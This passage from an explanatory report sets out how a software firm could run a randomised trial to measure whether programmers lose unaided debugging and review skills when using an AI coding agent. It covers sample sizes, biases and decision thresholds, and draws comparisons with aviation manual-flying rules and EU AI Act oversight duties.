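| Months 1 to 6 | Works with the agent | Works without it |
| End of month 6 | Withdrawal test | Same tests |
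| Months 7 to 9 | Works without the agent | Works without it |
| End of month 9 | Retention test | Same tests |

Months 7 to 9 are expensive because nobody has the agent, but they show whether a gap closes once people return to ordinary practice. If the firm won't pay for that, it can let the early group keep the agent and test everyone again after a year, while the late group still waits. That shows whether the gap grows with use, but not whether it closes without the agent. Ahmed and colleagues point out that deskilling may appear only after months or years, so a good result at six months isn't final. But once the late group gets the agent, the firm has no comparison group and can only track scores over time.

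### Planted errors and usage records

When half the changes in a test contain errors, people search harder than they would at work. The firm therefore also plants about ten errors per programmer in both groups' ordinary reviews over the six months, and removes any that reviewers miss before the code reaches a hospital. It tells everyone about this in advance.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The firm should be careful about applying this to individuals, because a programmer who catches 80% of errors in the long run will still miss four or more in about one of every eight sets of ten. The comparison between groups is much more reliable because each group has about 300 planted errors.

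The firm also records how people use the agent. Mitchell and colleagues list several warning signs: reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviews that take no longer when the work is more complex, fewer disagreements with the agent, and fewer requests for information when more is at stake. These records may help to explain a fall in test scores, but they can't replace the tests, because the same signs may appear when the agent improves. They also lose their value if people are judged by them, since a programmer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave a change open without reading it.

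Monitoring can discourage practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press report on a survey of just over 20 airlines, describes pilots who avoid flying by hand because they fear small deviations will show up in the flight data. The firm should therefore not share individual scores with line managers or use them in pay decisions.

For each junior, the firm counts the failures they traced from start to finish without the agent, and notes whether they were responsible for the repair. Catrinescu argues that juniors need to be answerable for such work as well as practise it. The count will probably fall as the agent improves and takes on more of the work. Juniors may also learn from the agent, so a falling count doesn't prove a loss of skill, but it is a reason to look at their test scores.

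### How many people it takes

A standard formula gives the number of people needed to compare two equal groups:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect size the firm wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the study's *power*) of detecting a real difference of size *d*.

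The formula gives roughly 390 people per group for a *d* of 0.2, about the loss in the second fraction experiment, and 29 for a *d* of 0.74, the gap in the Trio experiment. With 30 people in each group, the firm can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.72 or more. If the true loss were 0.2, the firm would have about a 12% chance of getting a statistically significant result. The confidence interval would extend about 0.5 either side of the estimate, so a finding of "no significant difference" would not rule out a serious loss.

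The tests before launch help a great deal, because the firm can use them to adjust for existing differences between people. If *r* is the correlation between people's first and later scores, the number of people needed falls to (1 − *r*²) times the original. A correlation of 0.7 cuts that number by about half or, if the number stays the same, lowers the smallest effect the firm can reliably detect from 0.72 to 0.52. Longer tests usually raise the correlation because luck affects their scores less.

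A study of 60 people is too small to detect a loss of 0.2, whatever the method of analysis. About 13 firms of this size would have to run the same study and pool their results to detect it, or about seven if they all adjusted for earlier scores. A single firm can still rule out a very large loss and watch for a trend.

### What could mislead the firm

Some programmers will leave or miss a test. Suppose the 30 members of the early group would have averaged 60 points, but six who would have averaged 40 leave before the test. The other 24 average 65, so the group seems to have gained five points although nobody improved. The firm should compare the earlier scores of those who left with the earlier scores of those who stayed, and ask leavers to take the tests before they go. Departures also raise the smallest detectable effect, from 0.52 to about 0.58 if 24 people are left in each group.

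People also improve at a test by taking it. Both groups take the same number of tests, so this doesn't by itself create a gap between them. But each test is a few hours of unaided practice, which may slow the skill loss the firm is looking for. *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, a study at Delft University of Technology, offers a way to check for this. The researchers trained 38 beginners to control a simulated aircraft's roll and pitch, then split them into three groups. One group was retested only after six months, one after three and six months, and one after two, four and six months. If the people tested more often do better at six months, the earlier tests probably refreshed their skill. The firm could make a similar comparison by having a third of each group skip the test at month 6, though that month's result would be less precise.

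Some of the late group will probably use AI anyway, as people did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots. If a quarter of the late group secretly used an agent as much as the early group did, and lost as much skill, a true loss of 0.4 would measure as 0.3. The firm would then need about 78% more people to detect it. Removing the rule-breakers from the analysis would be a mistake, because they may be the weakest programmers or the busiest. The firm would do better to compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to, ask anonymously about other tools, and hold the tests in a room with no outside devices.

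The two groups also work on the same system, so a programmer in the late group may review code that the agent wrote, or learn its methods from a colleague. The firm could avoid some of this by assigning whole teams at random, but teammates tend to resemble each other, so 60 people in teams provide less information than 60 unconnected people. With ten teams of six, and a tenth of the variation in scores lying between teams, they would provide about as much as 40 unconnected people. A firm this small is probably better off assigning individuals and recording who works with whom.

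The developer may replace the model in month 4. The result would then be an average over two agents, one of which nobody uses any more. The firm can ask the developer to keep the version fixed for six months. If the developer refuses, the firm should record the date of each change and check whether reviewing habits changed afterwards. The study would still be useful if the version changed, since much of the effect on skill may come from the setting, such as whether the agent edits files without asking.

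Finally, the tests may measure something the job no longer needs. A programmer who can't recall a command but can find the cause of a failure has lost little that matters to a hospital. The firm can check its tests by seeing whether people who score higher also handle real failures better. It should review the list of tests every year before it sees that year's scores. Otherwise a manager could dismiss any declining skill as unnecessary.

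### Deciding in advance what to do

The firm writes down before launch how it will respond to each possible result, because a manager who has seen output rise for six months will find it easy to explain away a bad score.

To choose sensible thresholds, it converts effect sizes into consequences. If repair times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, a loss of 0.2 means that an average failure lasts three minutes longer, and a loss of 0.5 means seven or eight. The firm and the hospitals agree on these rules for tracing failures:

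| Estimated loss, compared with the late group | Response |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.2 | Keep the agent as it is and test again in a year |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Make the agent ask for the programmer's own diagnosis first, and schedule practice without it |
| More than 0.5 | Stop using the agent to trace failures until scores recover |

Waiting for statistical significance would be a poor rule for a study this small, because it would nearly always lead to doing nothing. With the adjustment for earlier scores, a firm following the table's rules would respond needlessly about 14% of the time if the agent did no harm, and would miss a true loss of 0.5 about 5% of the time. Those odds are acceptable because the middle response takes little effort and is easy to reverse. If the firm applied the same thresholds to all three skills and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm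 would be more than a third. The firm might therefore want a second test before taking the most drastic step.

An average can also hide a shortage of capable people, so the firm requires that at least six programmers be able to repair the test system within an hour without AI. If the number falls below six, unaided practice begins at once, whatever the average. The firm also assigns the next suitable failure to any junior who hasn't traced one alone in the past three months, with a senior available to help.

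### What aviation asks of pilots

Airlines have dealt with the same problem for decades. FAA officials estimate that pilots use automated systems for 90% of flight time, though nobody has checked this across the industry.

US regulations (eCFR) require airline pilots to complete training in a full flight simulator every 24 months. The training includes slow flight, a departure and arrival flown by hand, flying without reliable airspeed readings, and recovering from a bounced landing.

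The FAA's advice goes further but isn't binding. It asks airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand in normal service, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival and possibly for a whole flight. The captain decides when, based on things like weather, traffic and tiredness. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless an airline has validated scientific evidence for the number. It also recommends regular tests of pilots' manual flying.

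*Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, is also voluntary and is more cautious about manual flying with passengers on board. It recommends that airlines carefully define the conditions for manual flying and monitor flight data, so they can weigh the benefits of practice against any loss of precision. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

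### Whether the aviation rules work

There is fairly good evidence that practice matters. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance much better than total experience did. The researchers didn't assign pilots to long-haul or short-haul work, so other differences between the fleets could have contributed, but a lack of experience doesn't easily explain the result.

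It is much less clear whether the advice leads to more practice. The FAA urged airlines to promote manual flying in January 2013. Three years later, an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), found that the FAA had not determined whether pilots were flying manually more often. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

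The tests also had a weakness, because pilots could use varying levels of automation in many graded exercises. One examiner said that most switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid mistakes. The auditors also cited a 2010 study in which 30 experienced pilots flew with only basic instruments. Their average scores for different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, below the FAA's standard of 4, although 80% of them said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

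Those findings predate the current simulator requirements and the 2022 guidance, and more recent evidence is limited. In the survey reported by Halldale, 30% of airlines admitted knowing little about how well their pilots flew by hand. Respondents also said that less experienced pilots practised less than experienced ones, which is a drawback of leaving the choice to individual pilots. None of these sources compares airlines that followed the guidance with airlines that didn't, so they can't show that the guidance has improved manual flying.

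The main lesson for the software firm is to test whether any practice it schedules works. It has no more evidence for one afternoon a week than airlines have for ten hours a month. If it needs scheduled practice, it could give half the programmers one afternoon a week and the other half one a month, then compare their test scores. With so few programmers, only a large difference would show. The firm should also switch the agent off during tests, because people will use whatever help is available.

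### Who should do the work

Only the firm can decide which skills it needs, assign access to the agent at random and give people time to practise. The firm is less suited to marking the tests, because a manager who chose the agent would be judging their own decision. An outside evaluator, such as a university or an industry association, could write and mark the tests, keep individual scores confidential and combine results from several firms.

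The developer can offer a fixed version of the model, a setting that asks for the user's own attempt, and a safe way to plant errors. Only the developer has enough users to randomise defaults across thousands of people, which could reveal small effects. But it has a commercial interest in the result, so it should publish its plan before the trial and let others check the data.

A regulator can require an assessment that a firm under commercial pressure would skip. The aviation audit shows that the regulator also has to check what happens afterwards. A regulator may still resist exact metrics. When the auditors recommended metrics for how well pilots monitor their automated systems, the FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but declined to base training on metrics.

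### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the people overseeing a system must be able to notice anomalies, avoid over-relying on it, interpret its output and override it. These abilities depend on skill, but Terren (2025) describes the duties of deploying organisations as mostly procedural, such as keeping records and assigning someone to oversee the system. For example, a hospital could appoint a trained doctor to oversee a diagnostic tool and never test how well she diagnoses without it.

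An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). A general coding agent like the software firm's would probably not count as high-risk.

The Act's original 2024 text also required organisations to ensure that staff who use AI have enough *AI literacy*, meaning that they understand what the systems can do and what risks they carry. An organisation should check how the 2026 amendments affect this duty before relying on the old wording. AI literacy is different from skill in the job, since a programmer can know how coding agents fail and still be unable to repair the booking system without one.

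None of the AI Act duties that Mitchell and colleagues or Terren describe requires an organisation to measure unassisted performance. American aviation law comes closer by requiring pilots to show at regular intervals that they can fly certain manoeuvres by hand. A similar rule for AI would make most sense in jobs where somebody must be able to take over quickly, such as surgery or running a power grid.
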